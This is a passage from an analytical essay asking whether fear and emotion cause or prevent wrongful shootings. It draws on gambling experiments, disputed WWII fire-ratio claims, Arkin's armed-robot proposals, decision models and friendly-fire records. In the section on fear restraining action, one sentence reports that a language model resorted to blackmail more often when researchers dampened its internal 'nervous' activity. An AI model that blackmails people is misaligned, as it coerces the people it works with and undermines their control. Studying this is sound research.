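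A lack of dread is probably not the whole problem. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes a reversed version of the game in which the penalties come immediately and the rewards come later. The good decks have the larger immediate penalties, so a player who simply didn't mind losses should have done well. The patients still chose badly, which suggests that they had trouble taking later consequences into account, whether good or bad.

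The order of the cards also affects performance. In the original game, the bad decks bring only gains at first, so players learn to prefer them and later have to reverse that preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then chose about as well as healthy people. Their difficulty may therefore lie in unlearning a preference. Poor scores are not very specific to ventromedial damage either. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* lists them after damage to several other regions, including the amygdala and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers do not usually regard as an emotional area.

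An agent with no emotions could win this game by keeping a running total for each deck. It would need to remember losses well and act on them. Fear may help people do both.

In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) designed a game in which the same kind of damage should be an advantage. Each player received $20 and had 20 chances to invest a dollar on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar, and tails paid $2.50. A dollar invested was worth $1.25 on average, and a player who invested every time had about a 13 per cent chance of ending with less than $20.

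| | Damage to emotion-related areas (15 people) | Healthy (19 people) | Damage to other areas (7 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final sum | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All three groups began by investing nearly every time. The healthy players and the patients with other damage then became more cautious, especially after losing, while the patients with damage to emotion-related areas carried on as before.

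The final sums exaggerate their advantage. Each investment was worth an extra 25 cents on average, so investing more often should have earned them about $1.30 more than the healthy players. They actually earned $2.90 more, and the remaining $1.60 was luck. The share of rounds in which each group invested is a better measure of how well it played, and that difference is large.

All 15 of these patients had already done poorly on the Iowa Gambling Task, so their brain damage had not made them better or worse at making decisions in general. In that task, players don't know the odds of each deck, so a player who avoids a deck after losing on it is learning from the loss. In the coin-toss game, the odds are known and never change, so losing one toss doesn't help predict the next. Shiv and colleagues draw the same contrast between unknown and known odds, but leave open whether the brain handles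 the two differently.

They also retell Damasio's story of a patient with ventromedial damage driving on an icy road. Other drivers panicked, braked and skidded. The patient remembered that braking was a mistake and drove across safely. Here too the right action was already known, and fear could only interfere.

Only three of the 15 patients had amygdala damage like S.M.'s, so the experiment shows the effect of blunted emotion in general more than the effect of missing fear. Still, it suggests when fear is likely to help. Soldiers and police officers seldom know the odds they face, so an officer who comes under fire from a doorway has learned something about that building and should be warier of it. But the officer would be generalizing too far from one event by then drawing a gun at every doorway in the city.

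### Riflemen who did not fire

Fear might stop people from shooting, just as it may stop them from investing. The most famous evidence comes from S. L. A. Marshall, an American journalist who became an army historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that at most a quarter of the infantrymen in a battle, and on average about 15 per cent, fired at the enemy at all.

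Marshall gave more than one explanation, as Fredric Smoler's article in American Heritage (1989) points out. One was that civilised upbringing gives men a fear of aggression so deep that it "stays his trigger finger". Another was that fear of danger makes the body inert. Both would reduce shooting, the first through reluctance to hurt others and the second through fear of getting hurt. Later writers, above all the former US Army officer Dave Grossman, built on the first explanation and argued that most people have an inborn resistance to killing that armies have to train out of them. A machine without emotions would have neither the reluctance to kill nor the fear of danger.

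Marshall probably never collected the data. He said the figures came from group interviews with rifle companies just after combat, but he gave the number of companies variously as about 400, 603 and "something over 500". The historian Roger Spiller calculated that, at two to four days per company, even 400 interviews would have kept Marshall busy until late 1946, more than a year after the war ended. John Westover, Marshall's assistant in Europe, could not remember him ever asking who had fired. Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no sign of the necessary calculations.

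Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, adds the testimony of Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to similar interviews in Korea in 1953. Brennan thought the interviews were good at reconstructing a fight, but recalled that who had fired came up only in passing. Chambers concludes that the famous figure was probably a guess. Westover was kinder, maintaining in a passage in History News Network's *Why Does the NYT Continue to Cite Historian S.L.A. Marshall* that Marshall's generalisations "contained the essence of truth". He estimated that Marshall had done perhaps a hundred interviews during the war.

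The battle Marshall studied most closely suggests the opposite. On Makin Island in the Pacific in November 1943, an American engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees. Men began shooting at trees and bushes. The engineer admitted he had seen nobody and had only heard firing, but the men ignored shouted orders to stop. The army's account of the battle, which drew on Marshall's own manuscript, described "trigger-happy" men and a "wave of shooting hysteria".

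Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, found much the same complaint in questionnaires that Canadian officers filled in about their battle experience. The officers often criticised undisciplined shooting, and none mentioned men who failed to shoot. A wartime survey of American soldiers likewise found that firing before seeing a target was a far more common mistake among new replacements than freezing. Samuel Stouffer, who led the survey, attributed the early firing to anxiety.

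Even if Marshall's figures were right, they would not show that emotion held the men back. Engen writes that some soldiers could see no target, some had orders to wait, and many did not want to give away their position. An emotionless agent would hold fire for the same reasons. Marshall also seems to have interviewed each company about a single action, so he could not know whether the same men held back in every fight or different men did each time.

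His claim did affect how some soldiers behaved. Spiller describes an inexperienced American lieutenant in Vietnam in 1971 whose South Vietnamese patrol walked into an ambush. While the seasoned soldiers took cover, the lieutenant jumped up and emptied his rifle. He explained that his instructors had taught him that only a quarter of troops fire, so a leader had to set an example by shooting back at once. He may well have been frightened, but a calm officer with the same training could have done the same.

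Laboratory experiments are better evidence that fear can hold back an action. In one by Robinson and colleagues, the threat of shock reduced wrong key presses. Nervousness may also restrain misconduct, since one language model blackmailed more often when researchers reduced its internal activity linked to the word "nervous". We can't infer much from either result about how often fear stops a soldier from shooting the wrong person.

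### Compassion against rules

Critics of Arkin's case for armed robots mostly point to compassion. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, partly because they would lack human qualities that help to protect civilians. A soldier may pity a frightened family or dread killing a child. The report also warned that a dictator could use such weapons against his own people without worrying that soldiers would refuse to shoot.

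Philosophers have made related arguments. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who could not bring themselves to shoot an enemy who suddenly looked like an ordinary man. In one, George Orwell, fighting in Spain, spared a soldier running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, and that a machine that did the right thing would still not do it for the right reasons. Others cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of incoming missiles was false.

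Arkin replies that rules can prevent these errors. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and on soldiers who surrender, and a robot could apply them without feeling anything. He designed software called an "ethical governor" that would check each proposed attack against those laws and the mission's orders, and block any that broke them. He also proposed a crude substitute for guilt, in which a robot that caused more unintended harm than it had predicted would gradually lose access to its weapons.

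S.M.'s life counts against the idea that fear keeps people from violence. She feels almost no fear, yet she has never been convicted of a crime and has often been the victim of one. When she rated her emotions several times a day for three months, she also gave guilt and shame the lowest possible rating, though perhaps she had done nothing to feel guilty about. She is only one person, and she was never a soldier ordered to shoot.

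*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* finds that people with psychopathy resemble patients with amygdala damage in several ways, including weaker startle responses and less experience of fear. *The Amygdala and Politics* associates psychopathic traits with low empathy and more aggression as well as low fear. S.M. also lacks fear but has no record of violence, so the lack of empathy may matter more. This gives some support to the critics' argument about compassion but very little to their argument about fear. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and an emotionless robot would also lack the anger and selfish motives that can make a person without empathy dangerous.

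Compassion is also an unreliable protection. A robot without emotions would lack pity, but it would also lack the anger associated with mistreatment of civilians in the Iraq survey. Rules and training can partly restrain people. Canadian instructors told soldiers to hold their fire until the enemy was close, even if they were "frantically excited". Some units managed this, but the many complaints about wasted ammunition suggest that others did not. A machine should follow such a rule more consistently, which is a point in Arkin's favour.

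Rules would not have saved the man with the trousers, because the laws of war allowed Orwell to shoot him. If we only want soldiers to obey the law, a robot that fired would have done nothing wrong. If we also want them to show mercy towards lawful targets, Arkin would have to write that mercy into the robot's rules, and it is hard to list in advance every sight that might move someone to pity.

In March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers at My Lai while meeting almost no resistance, so fear of return fire can hardly explain the massacre. The killing was already illegal, but neither the law nor compassion stopped most of the men. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of fleeing villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked.

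A robot that recognised the villagers as civilians and obeyed the law would have behaved better than most of the soldiers. But their commander had told them that the civilians would be away at market and that anyone left would be the enemy. A robot that trusted this briefing could also have fired on the villagers without breaking its rules. Thompson could see that the dead included women and small children, and he believed what he saw over what the soldiers had been told. A robot would have needed to do the same, and to have permission to act on what it saw.

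## How ambiguous evidence, unequal costs and short deadlines produce wrong shots

A robot with no feelings could shoot the wrong people because its briefing was false, but it could also do so with an accurate briefing. When the evidence is ambiguous, even the best available policy produces some wrong shots, and it may produce many if failing to shoot an attacker is much worse than shooting someone harmless.

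### Firing at the lowest expected cost

Suppose an emotionless agent must decide now whether to fire. Correct decisions cost nothing, a false alarm costs C(false alarm) and a miss costs C(miss). Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, given everything the agent knows. Firing then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Firing is cheaper when

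p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If failing to fire at a hostile target is as bad as firing at a harmless one, the agent should fire when hostility is more likely than not. If failing to fire is 100 times as bad, the agent should fire whenever the probability of hostility exceeds 1/101, or just under 1 per cent.

Suppose this agent faces 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are hostile. Its sensors reduce each contact to a single score. Harmless contacts average 0 and hostile ones average 2, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The agent therefore tells them apart about as well as Officer A does.

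A hostile contact is exp(2x − 2) times as likely as a harmless one to produce a score of x. This ratio is the height of the hostile bell curve at x divided by the height of the harmless one. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard equation, under which the agent acts only when the ratio exceeds the number of harmless contacts per hostile one (here 980/20 = 49) multiplied by C(false alarm)/C(miss).

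If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the agent fires when the ratio exceeds 0.49. Taking logarithms gives 2x − 2 = −0.71, so the cut-off is a score of 0.64. About 26 per cent of harmless contacts (255 of 980) and 91 per cent of hostile ones (about 18 of 20) score above that. If the two errors are equally bad, the ratio must exceed 49 and the cut-off rises to 2.95. The agent then fires on about two harmless contacts but stops only about three hostile ones.

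| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Fires when the chance of hostility exceeds | Harmless contacts fired on (of 980) | Hostile contacts stopped (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 36 | 12 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 255 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 680 | 20 |

In the 100-to-1 case, 93 per cent of the agent's shots hit someone harmless, yet a more restrained policy would do worse by the agent's own standards. Counting each false alarm as one unit of loss, the 255 wrong shots and roughly two misses add up to about 430 units. With the cut-off of 2.95, the total would be about 1,660, nearly all of it from misses. An investigator who saw only the agent's shots might well conclude that it had panicked.

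The agent even fires at about 100 contacts whose scores, between 0.64 and 1, look more harmless than hostile. It fires when the probability of hostility is above 1 per cent, and the base rate is already 2 per cent. It would therefore fire at a contact it knew nothing about, and it holds fire only when the evidence is reassuring enough.

Better evidence reduces both kinds of error. If the average scores were three standard deviations apart instead of two, the same agent with the same costs would fire on about 101 harmless contacts and stop 19 hostile ones. This supports Arkin's argument about better sensors, which does not depend on emotion.

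### What an expendable robot gains

Arkin's argument about self-preservation concerns the harm done by a miss. Suppose that 90 of the 100 units of harm in the example represent the soldier's own life and the other 10 represent harm to other people. If the soldier is replaced with a robot that its commander is willing to lose, the harm from a miss falls to about 10 units. The robot then fires only when the chance of hostility reaches 9 per cent, and wrong shots fall from 255 to 36. It also lets through six or seven more attackers, but each does much less harm.

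That large benefit disappears if the robot is guarding something valuable. A robot that protects a ship or an army unit has to account for the lives of everyone aboard or nearby. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, it would fire on about 680 of the 980 harmless contacts, even though it has no fear for itself.

The decision to fire depends just as much on what the contact might be if it is harmless. Suppose that all lives count equally and that a missed attack would kill all 300 people on a ship. If the contact is either an attacker or a fishing boat with a crew of three, a missed attack would kill 100 times as many people as firing on the boat. If it is either an attacker or an airliner carrying 300 people, either mistake would kill the same number, and the ship should hold fire unless an attack is more likely than not.

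Somebody has to choose these numbers, and few commanders would write down that missing one attacker is as bad as killing a thousand bystanders. But an order to protect the ship at all costs implies a ratio at least that high. A robot that followed the order consistently would act on that ratio even when a sailor might hesitate.

When both errors are disastrous, moving the threshold for firing makes one less likely only by making the other more likely. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024) models how animals come to detect and act on cues. In the model, the best bias towards acting depends on the difference between the harms of the two errors, each weighted by how often its situation arises, while the best amount of effort to put into telling the situations apart depends on the sum of those weighted harms. A ship that may encounter both airliners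 and attackers should therefore put a lot of effort into identification.

### Fear as a smoke detector

Natural selection may have built a similar rule into fear. Nettle and Bateson (2012) suggest thinking of emotions as detectors that identify a kind of situation and trigger changes in body and mind that help the animal deal with it. Fear has to be sensitive enough to keep the animal from being eaten, but not so sensitive that the animal wastes energy running from the wind.

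The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls the resulting pattern the smoke detector principle. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn toast because they want one that never misses a fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1 per cent.

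His formula, which divides the cost of responding by the cost of the attack, is equivalent to the one above. Running uses 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, so a miss is worse than a correct escape by 9,900 calories, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is again 1 per cent.

Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of such responses will be false alarms, but this is true only of noises right at the threshold. Some noises are much stronger evidence of danger, so the share across all responses will be lower. In the example with 1,000 contacts, where the threshold was also about 1 per cent, 93 per cent of the shots were false alarms. Most responses will still be false alarms, and Nesse recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he could not at first believe his calculations.

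In 2000, the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss extended this reasoning from bodily defences to judgement. They proposed, in their error management theory, that when one kind of mistake did more harm than another over evolutionary history, selection favoured minds biased towards the less harmful one. A person who often mistakes a stick for a snake may make more errors than an unbiased observer and still live longer. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) describe the idea as a general engineering principle that applies wherever the evidence is uncertain and some errors do more harm than others.

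It is hard to tell an inherited bias from a sensible response to present consequences. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) uses a mathematical model and an experiment to study both. When one error had worse consequences than another, that difference was enough to make people commit the worse error less often and the other more often. In the model, an inherited bias could also distort beliefs, but unless the bias was strong, beliefs often still moved in the right direction. A jumpy sentry is therefore weak evidence of an evolved tendency to see enemies everywhere, since the sentry's orders might explain the same behaviour.

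The two explanations differ in what the sentry believes. A cost-minimising sentry fires despite believing the contact is 98 per cent likely to be harmless, whereas one with a distorted belief fires because the contact seems hostile. If their orders changed so that shooting a civilian became the worse mistake, the cost-minimising sentry would stop at once, but the other would still see enemies and might keep shooting.

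Both the smoke detector principle and the rule for firing treat each alarm as a separate decision. Trimmer and colleagues show that this can give the wrong answer when decisions follow one another. In their model, an animal uses one unit of energy per turn and gains two by feeding. It dies if it runs out of energy or feeds while a predator is present, and it must store ten units to breed. When the chance of a predator rose from 5 to 20 per cent, the animal did best by fleeing only at stronger signs of danger. An animal that fled at every rustle would get hungrier and still face the same danger later. Hiding is worthwhile, though, if the danger is likely to pass soon.

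Limited ammunition can restrain an armed agent about as much as removing its need to protect itself. In the 100-to-1 example, the agent fires about 273 times. If it had only 50 missiles for the 1,000 contacts, it would do best to fire only at the contacts with the highest scores, and would hit about 38 harmless contacts and 12 hostile ones.

### Caution without danger

Anxiety makes people hesitate as well as flee, but hesitation can also result from a calculation. In experiments on anxious rats, a hungry rat that has decided to fetch food from a place where it sometimes gets a shock waits before setting off. *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations* (Bach, 2015) examines why the rat waits when the delay gives it no new information and the food may disappear.

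Bach supposed that an animal picks the moment t with the best expected result:

value of going at t = (gain × chance that the food is still there) − (loss × chance of getting caught)

If the danger never changes, waiting only risks losing the food, so the animal should go at once, however much it stands to lose. But in nature, food often attracts predators too, and they lose interest after a while. If the danger is greatest when the food appears and then fades faster than the food disappears, the animal should wait. It should wait longer if the danger is greater overall or if it has more to lose.

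People behaved as the second account predicts. In a computer game, 20 volunteers left a safe square to collect tokens while a "sleeping predator" might wake and take everything they had collected in that round. Its chance of waking was 10, 20 or 30 per cent for each tenth of a second they spent outside. Players took longer to set off when the predator was more likely to wake and when they had more tokens to lose. Waiting did not make them better at moving in the right direction.

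The delay was a mistake in this game, because the danger was constant and the tokens vanished after 1.25 seconds on average. Delaying would have been the best strategy in a world where danger fades. An emotionless agent that had learned about danger in such a world would make the same mistake until it learned the game's rules.

The delay did not depend on fear of predators. Bach replaced the predator with a lever and bursts of "static" that wiped out the tokens, and 22 other volunteers still hesitated more when they had more to lose or the risk was higher. They responded faster overall, though, in about 501 milliseconds compared with 576 in the first game. How anxious people felt before playing did not predict their delays. Risk did affect delays differently in people with more anxious personalities, which *Modeling Trait Anxiety* attributes to different expectations about threats.

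Other experiments suggest that this caution depends only partly on its consequences. In a follow-up, *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition*, people hesitated less when waiting increased the danger, as a calculating agent would. But in *Threat of Shock and Aversive Inhibition*, the threat of shock slowed people specifically when they had to act to avoid a punishment. Caution didn't help them there, and the researchers suspect that a reflex to hold back was overriding what people had learned.

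### When fear counts as an error

If fear sometimes sets a sensible threshold for shooting, it is not always to blame when a frightened person makes a mistake. We have to compare the person's threshold with the one that the real odds and consequences would justify. The Dutch officers shot more surrendering suspects when a cannon could hit the officers with a plastic bullet. They may have given being hit about the right weight or far too much, but nobody measured how much they minded it.

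The smoke detector principle applies only when the response does little harm. Ducking behind a car takes a few seconds, so it makes sense even at a 1 per cent chance of a gun. Shooting someone may kill them. If the officer's life and the suspect's count equally, and wrongly shooting or wrongly holding fire would each kill one of them, the officer should shoot only when the chance of a gun is above 50 per cent.

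An emotionless agent could keep a separate threshold for each action. Fear prepares the whole body at once, and it evolved long before guns, when it mostly triggered running, freezing or hiding. A person who becomes alarmed at a 1 per cent chance of danger is right to be alarmed, but if that alarm also makes them shoot, they are making an error, because a threshold that suits responses that do little harm when mistaken is too low for one that can kill.

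Fear also counts as an error when it responds to something irrelevant. A soldier who was nearly killed in one village in the morning may fire sooner in another that afternoon. He has learned something useful if the second village is as dangerous as the first, but if it isn't, he is shooting people because of what happened somewhere else. Fear that makes him worse at aiming or at telling threats from non-threats is always an error, because seeing or shooting worse can't help, however harmful each kind of mistake is.

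### Why a deadline causes mistakes

So far the agent has had to decide using only the evidence it already had. Usually it can wait for more, so it must also decide when to stop waiting.

Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model. The decision-maker keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at zero. On average the total drifts towards the correct answer at a rate v, but random noise pushes it up and down. If the total reaches an upper bound, a, the person shoots, and if it reaches the lower bound, −a, the person doesn't. A higher v means clearer evidence, and a higher a means a more patient decision-maker. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas that simplify as follows when the noise has a standard size of one:

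error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va)

Here tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as va grows. With v = 1, the results are:

| Bound (a) | Error rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 1.36 |
| 1.0 | 12% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |

Cutting the bound from 1.5 to 0.5 makes decisions about six times as fast and errors between five and six times as common. Both changes occur because the agent stops looking sooner, since its perception is as accurate as before and it has no emotions.

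Having to answer at a fixed time causes even more errors. An agent that always stopped after 0.23 units of time and chose the side with more evidence would be wrong 32 per cent of the time. An agent that could vary its stopping time, but still averaged 0.23 units, would be wrong 27 per cent of the time, because it would decide clear cases quickly and use the time saved on doubtful ones.

Clearer evidence helps a lot under time pressure. If v doubles, the agent can reach a 5 per cent error rate in 0.34 units of time instead of 1.36. Practice can raise v, but only up to a point. In the model of learning in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, practice amplifies the useful signal until noise in the input prevents further improvement. For example, training could not teach an officer to recognise a phone that is still in a pocket.

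A steady stream of contacts also creates time pressure, even if no single contact has a deadline. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) explains that raising the bound improves accuracy but slows decisions, so the rate of correct decisions usually peaks at an intermediate bound. With v = 1, an agent maximising that rate should accept errors in about 10 per cent of cases if the gap between a decision and the next contact is five time units, and about 31 per cent if the gap is one unit. These figures assume that a wrong decision has no consequence beyond the time it took, so an agent that also weighed the harm of killing people by mistake would decide more slowly.

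This gives Arkin's robot a second advantage. A soldier facing a man who may draw a gun has to decide within a fraction of a second, as the experiment on raising and firing a pistol showed, but a robot that can risk being shot can wait for clearer evidence. In the example above, waiting would cut its errors from 27 to 5 per cent. The advantage depends on the robot being the only target. If a missile is heading for a ship, the time left before impact is the same whether or not the defence system is programmed to preserve itself.

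Unequal costs and base rates can also shift the model's starting point. Suppose v and a are both 1. An agent whose running total starts at zero makes each error 12 per cent of the time. If the total instead starts halfway to the "shoot" bound, the agent fails to shoot only 3 per cent of armed suspects but shoots 36 per cent of unarmed ones. It also decides faster about armed suspects, taking 0.44 units of time on average, against 0.79 for unarmed ones. If both errors were equally bad, this head start would be right for an agent that expected about 73 per cent of suspects to be armed. An officer with the same head start on a street where few people carry guns would shoot far too many people.

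### Fitting the model to shooting decisions

In *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, Timothy Pleskac, Joseph Cesario and David Johnson used this model to analyse the shooting game. Their four data sets came from a total of 318 white American students, who saw photographs of Black and white men holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a wallet or camera. The students pressed one button to shoot and another to hold fire. From the choices and response times, the researchers estimated where each person's evidence started, how fast it built up, how far apart the bounds were, and how much of the response time went on seeing the picture and pressing the button.

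The scoring favored shooting when in doubt. Players gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, and lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. The right choice was therefore worth 25 points more than the wrong one when the man was unarmed and 50 more when he was armed, so a player should shoot whenever the chance of a gun exceeds 25/(25 + 50), or one third. Half of the men had guns, so a player who saw nothing at all would lose an average of 5 points per round by shooting and 17.5 by not shooting. In all four sets of data, the students' starting point was closer to "shoot", as we would expect from these payoffs.

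The game also set a time limit, which differed between the sets of data:

| Time limit | Students | Distance between the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 850 ms | 56 | 1.36 |
| 750 ms | 38 | 1.10 |
| 630 ms | 116 | 1.04 |
| 630 ms | 108 | 0.99 |

The distance between the bounds is twice the a used above, so a fell from about 0.7 to 0.5 as the limit tightened. The evidence also built up more slowly under the shorter limits. Time pressure therefore seems to have both worsened the students' evidence and made them settle for less of it. None of the students was in any danger, yet those given 750 milliseconds shot 10 to 12 per cent of unarmed men, depending on the man's race, and the group of 108 given 630 milliseconds shot 28 to 31 per cent. These were different students in slightly different experiments, so the 120 milliseconds may not account for the whole difference.

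Ambiguity reduced accuracy in both experiments, but it made wrong shots less common in one and more common in the other. When the researchers blurred the object in the man's hand, the students shot fewer unarmed men, 10 per cent instead of 12, but failed to shoot more armed ones, 13 per cent instead of 9. In the experiment by Cantelon and colleagues, ambiguous camouflage more than doubled wrong shots. This is probably because a blend of two uniforms makes friends look more like enemies, whereas a blurred phone seems to look less like a gun than a clear one does.

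Race mostly affected how the evidence built up. Across the four sets of data, evidence for shooting built up faster when students saw a gun in a Black man's hand than when they saw the same gun in a white man's hand. The starting point did not differ by race, so students were no more inclined to shoot a Black man than a white man before they saw what he was holding. They required slightly more evidence before deciding about Black men. Giving them more time would reduce their errors but would not remove the bias in how the evidence built up. A machine that had learned the same association from biased data would have the same problem.

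Students pressing buttons are a poor stand-in for police officers, so it is useful that Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac also tested sworn officers in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (2018). The officers showed no racial bias in whom they shot. Race shifted their initial leaning toward or away from shooting, but not how they accumulated evidence. The racial bias among civilians also disappeared when the researchers told them the man's race in advance, as a dispatcher might.

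Information from a dispatcher can also be wrong. In November 2014 a dispatcher told Cleveland police that a Black male was pointing a gun at people. The officer who arrived shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with an airsoft pistol, within seconds. Johnson and colleagues estimate, from a newspaper database, that officers had been told whether the suspect was armed in 55 per cent of police shootings. In their model, a warning that the suspect is armed could move the starting point towards "shoot" or make an ordinary movement look more threatening. Either way, the officer would need less evidence from the scene to shoot.

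The most realistic test so far is Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues (2025), *Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator*, in which 659 Milwaukee officers watched roughly 25-second films of common police encounters and fired a realistic handgun if they thought they should. For example, a driver might reach into his glove box and bring out either his registration or a gun. The scenario accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in decisions to shoot, the particular suspect for 12 per cent, and differences between officers for only 7 per cent.

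If nervous officers caused most of the wrong shots, we might expect officers to differ more in how often they fired them. Fear could still be part of the situation's effect, because a frightening scenario can frighten everyone. Officers differed much more in whether they took hold of their gun, which may reflect temperament, training or habit.

Pleskac and colleagues found that the scenario and the suspect's behaviour mattered mainly by changing how ready officers were to shoot before the object came into view, which the model represents as a starting point. This conclusion is somewhat tentative, because there were too few trials to let the scenario affect every part of the model at once, so the researchers had to choose the version that fitted best. The starting point also combines everything the officer had seen and felt in the previous 25 seconds. An officer frightened by an angry driver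 would have the same starting point as one who had calmly concluded that angry drivers are more dangerous, so researchers cannot use the model to tell them apart.

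## Friendly fire and the shooting down of airliners

Nobody measures a gunner's fear during a real attack, so most of the evidence about shootings comes from later investigations. Investigators' records suggest that soldiers attack their own side mainly because they don't know where it is. The records contain little about fear, but few investigators have looked for it.

### What the accident records count

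Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory began cataloguing friendly fire incidents in 1996, using histories, memoirs, obituaries and websites. Syms (2008), in *Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts*, describes a collection of about 2,300 incidents. In 40 per cent of them, the shooter failed to recognise the target from its physical features, or had no way to. Errors in command and control, the passing of orders and information between units, occurred in 37 per cent. Often both happened, with a unit not knowing where its neighbours were and then mistaking them for the enemy.

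The laboratory's analysts sorted the causes into nine categories, plus one for unknown causes. Syms does not list the nine, so fear may or may not be among them. The analysts recorded about 1.5 causes per incident. Syms thinks this is far too few, because closer study usually turns up more.

Another British team did look closely at ten incidents, all from operations in or over Iraq between 1991 and 2003. Working mainly from the reports of official boards of inquiry, it sorted the contributing factors into 12 groups, which were divided into 57 more specific codes. It found 200 factors, an average of 20 per incident.

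| Group of factors | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| Communication and the handling of information | 42 |
| Command and control | 27 |
| Procedures and rules for opening fire | 27 |
| Mistaken identification of the target | 25 |
| Cognitive factors, such as attention and workload | 22 |
| Teamwork | 15 |
| Preparation before deployment | 14 |
| Awareness of the situation | 10 |
| Physical and physiological state | 9 |
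| Equipment | 5 |
| Environment | 3 |
| Layout of the vehicle or aircraft | 1 |

Fear had its own code in the group for physical and physiological states, alongside stress, anxiety, confusion, arousal and fatigue. These six accounted for only nine of the 200 factors. It is hard to know how far to trust that number, because a board of inquiry can check a map or a radio log, but fear leaves no such record and a soldier may not want to admit to it. The count also gives every factor the same weight, so a moment of panic counts the same as a badly worded briefing. Some effects of fear may also have been coded under "cognitive factors", which include expecting to see an enemy.

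*Errors in the Heat of Battle* (Katherine Wilson, Salas and colleagues, 2007) cites a US Army analysis with broadly similar results. The analysis attributed 45 per cent of ground incidents before the 1991 Gulf War to poor coordination, 29 per cent to misidentification and 19 per cent to inexperienced troops. Inexperienced soldiers may well be more frightened than others, but they also know less.

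A later Army study by Catherine Webb and Kate Hewett counted 55 incidents between September 2001 and March 2008. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, 40 of these were in the most serious class, and they killed 30 Army personnel. Webb and Hewett named human error as a primary cause of many incidents and thought better supervision and leadership might do the most to prevent them. "Human error" covers both a panicked shot and a calm misreading of a map, so the label doesn't help separate fear from the other causes.

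Some specialists give emotion a larger role. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (Greitzer and Andrews, 2008) lists stress and emotions among the main contributors to friendly fire, along with lack of sleep, poor situational awareness and lack of training.

These percentages don't measure how many incidents would be prevented if one cause were removed. *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a computer simulation of land combat in which friendly fire vanished if every unit knew where all the others were, or if instead every weapon could perfectly distinguish friend from foe. Many incidents that better radios would have prevented might likewise not have happened without fear.

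Syms also compares friendly fire rates across wars, counting incidents per day of combat for each battalion-sized unit. The British rate was 0.08 in the Falklands in 1982, 0.23 in the short, intense Kuwait campaign of 1991, and 0.07 in Iraq in 2003. A sample from Normandy in 1944 gave about 0.1. Because the rate stayed steady over those 60 years despite enormous changes in weapons and sensors, Syms concludes that it depends more on people than on equipment, as people keep making errors in stressful places when information is missing or ambiguous. But stress and missing information were both present in all four campaigns, so the steady rate can't show which mattered more.

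### How danger enters the rules

Armed forces often write a response to danger into their orders, so even an agent without emotions would have to follow it. *Avoiding Fratricide* explains that US Navy fighter pilots defending an aircraft carrier in wartime treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show otherwise, because a single attacker could disable the ship. Pilots protecting a large area with several layers of defence assume that the same aircraft might be friendly, because someone behind them will get another chance to stop it.

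Tank crews are in a situation more like the carrier's. The tank that shoots first has a large advantage, and a crew that hesitates may die. According to the study, the more danger soldiers feel they are in, the less evidence they need before firing, until they hold fire only if they are confident that the target is not an enemy. Fear would have that effect, but so would following the formula for minimizing expected loss when deciding whether to fire.

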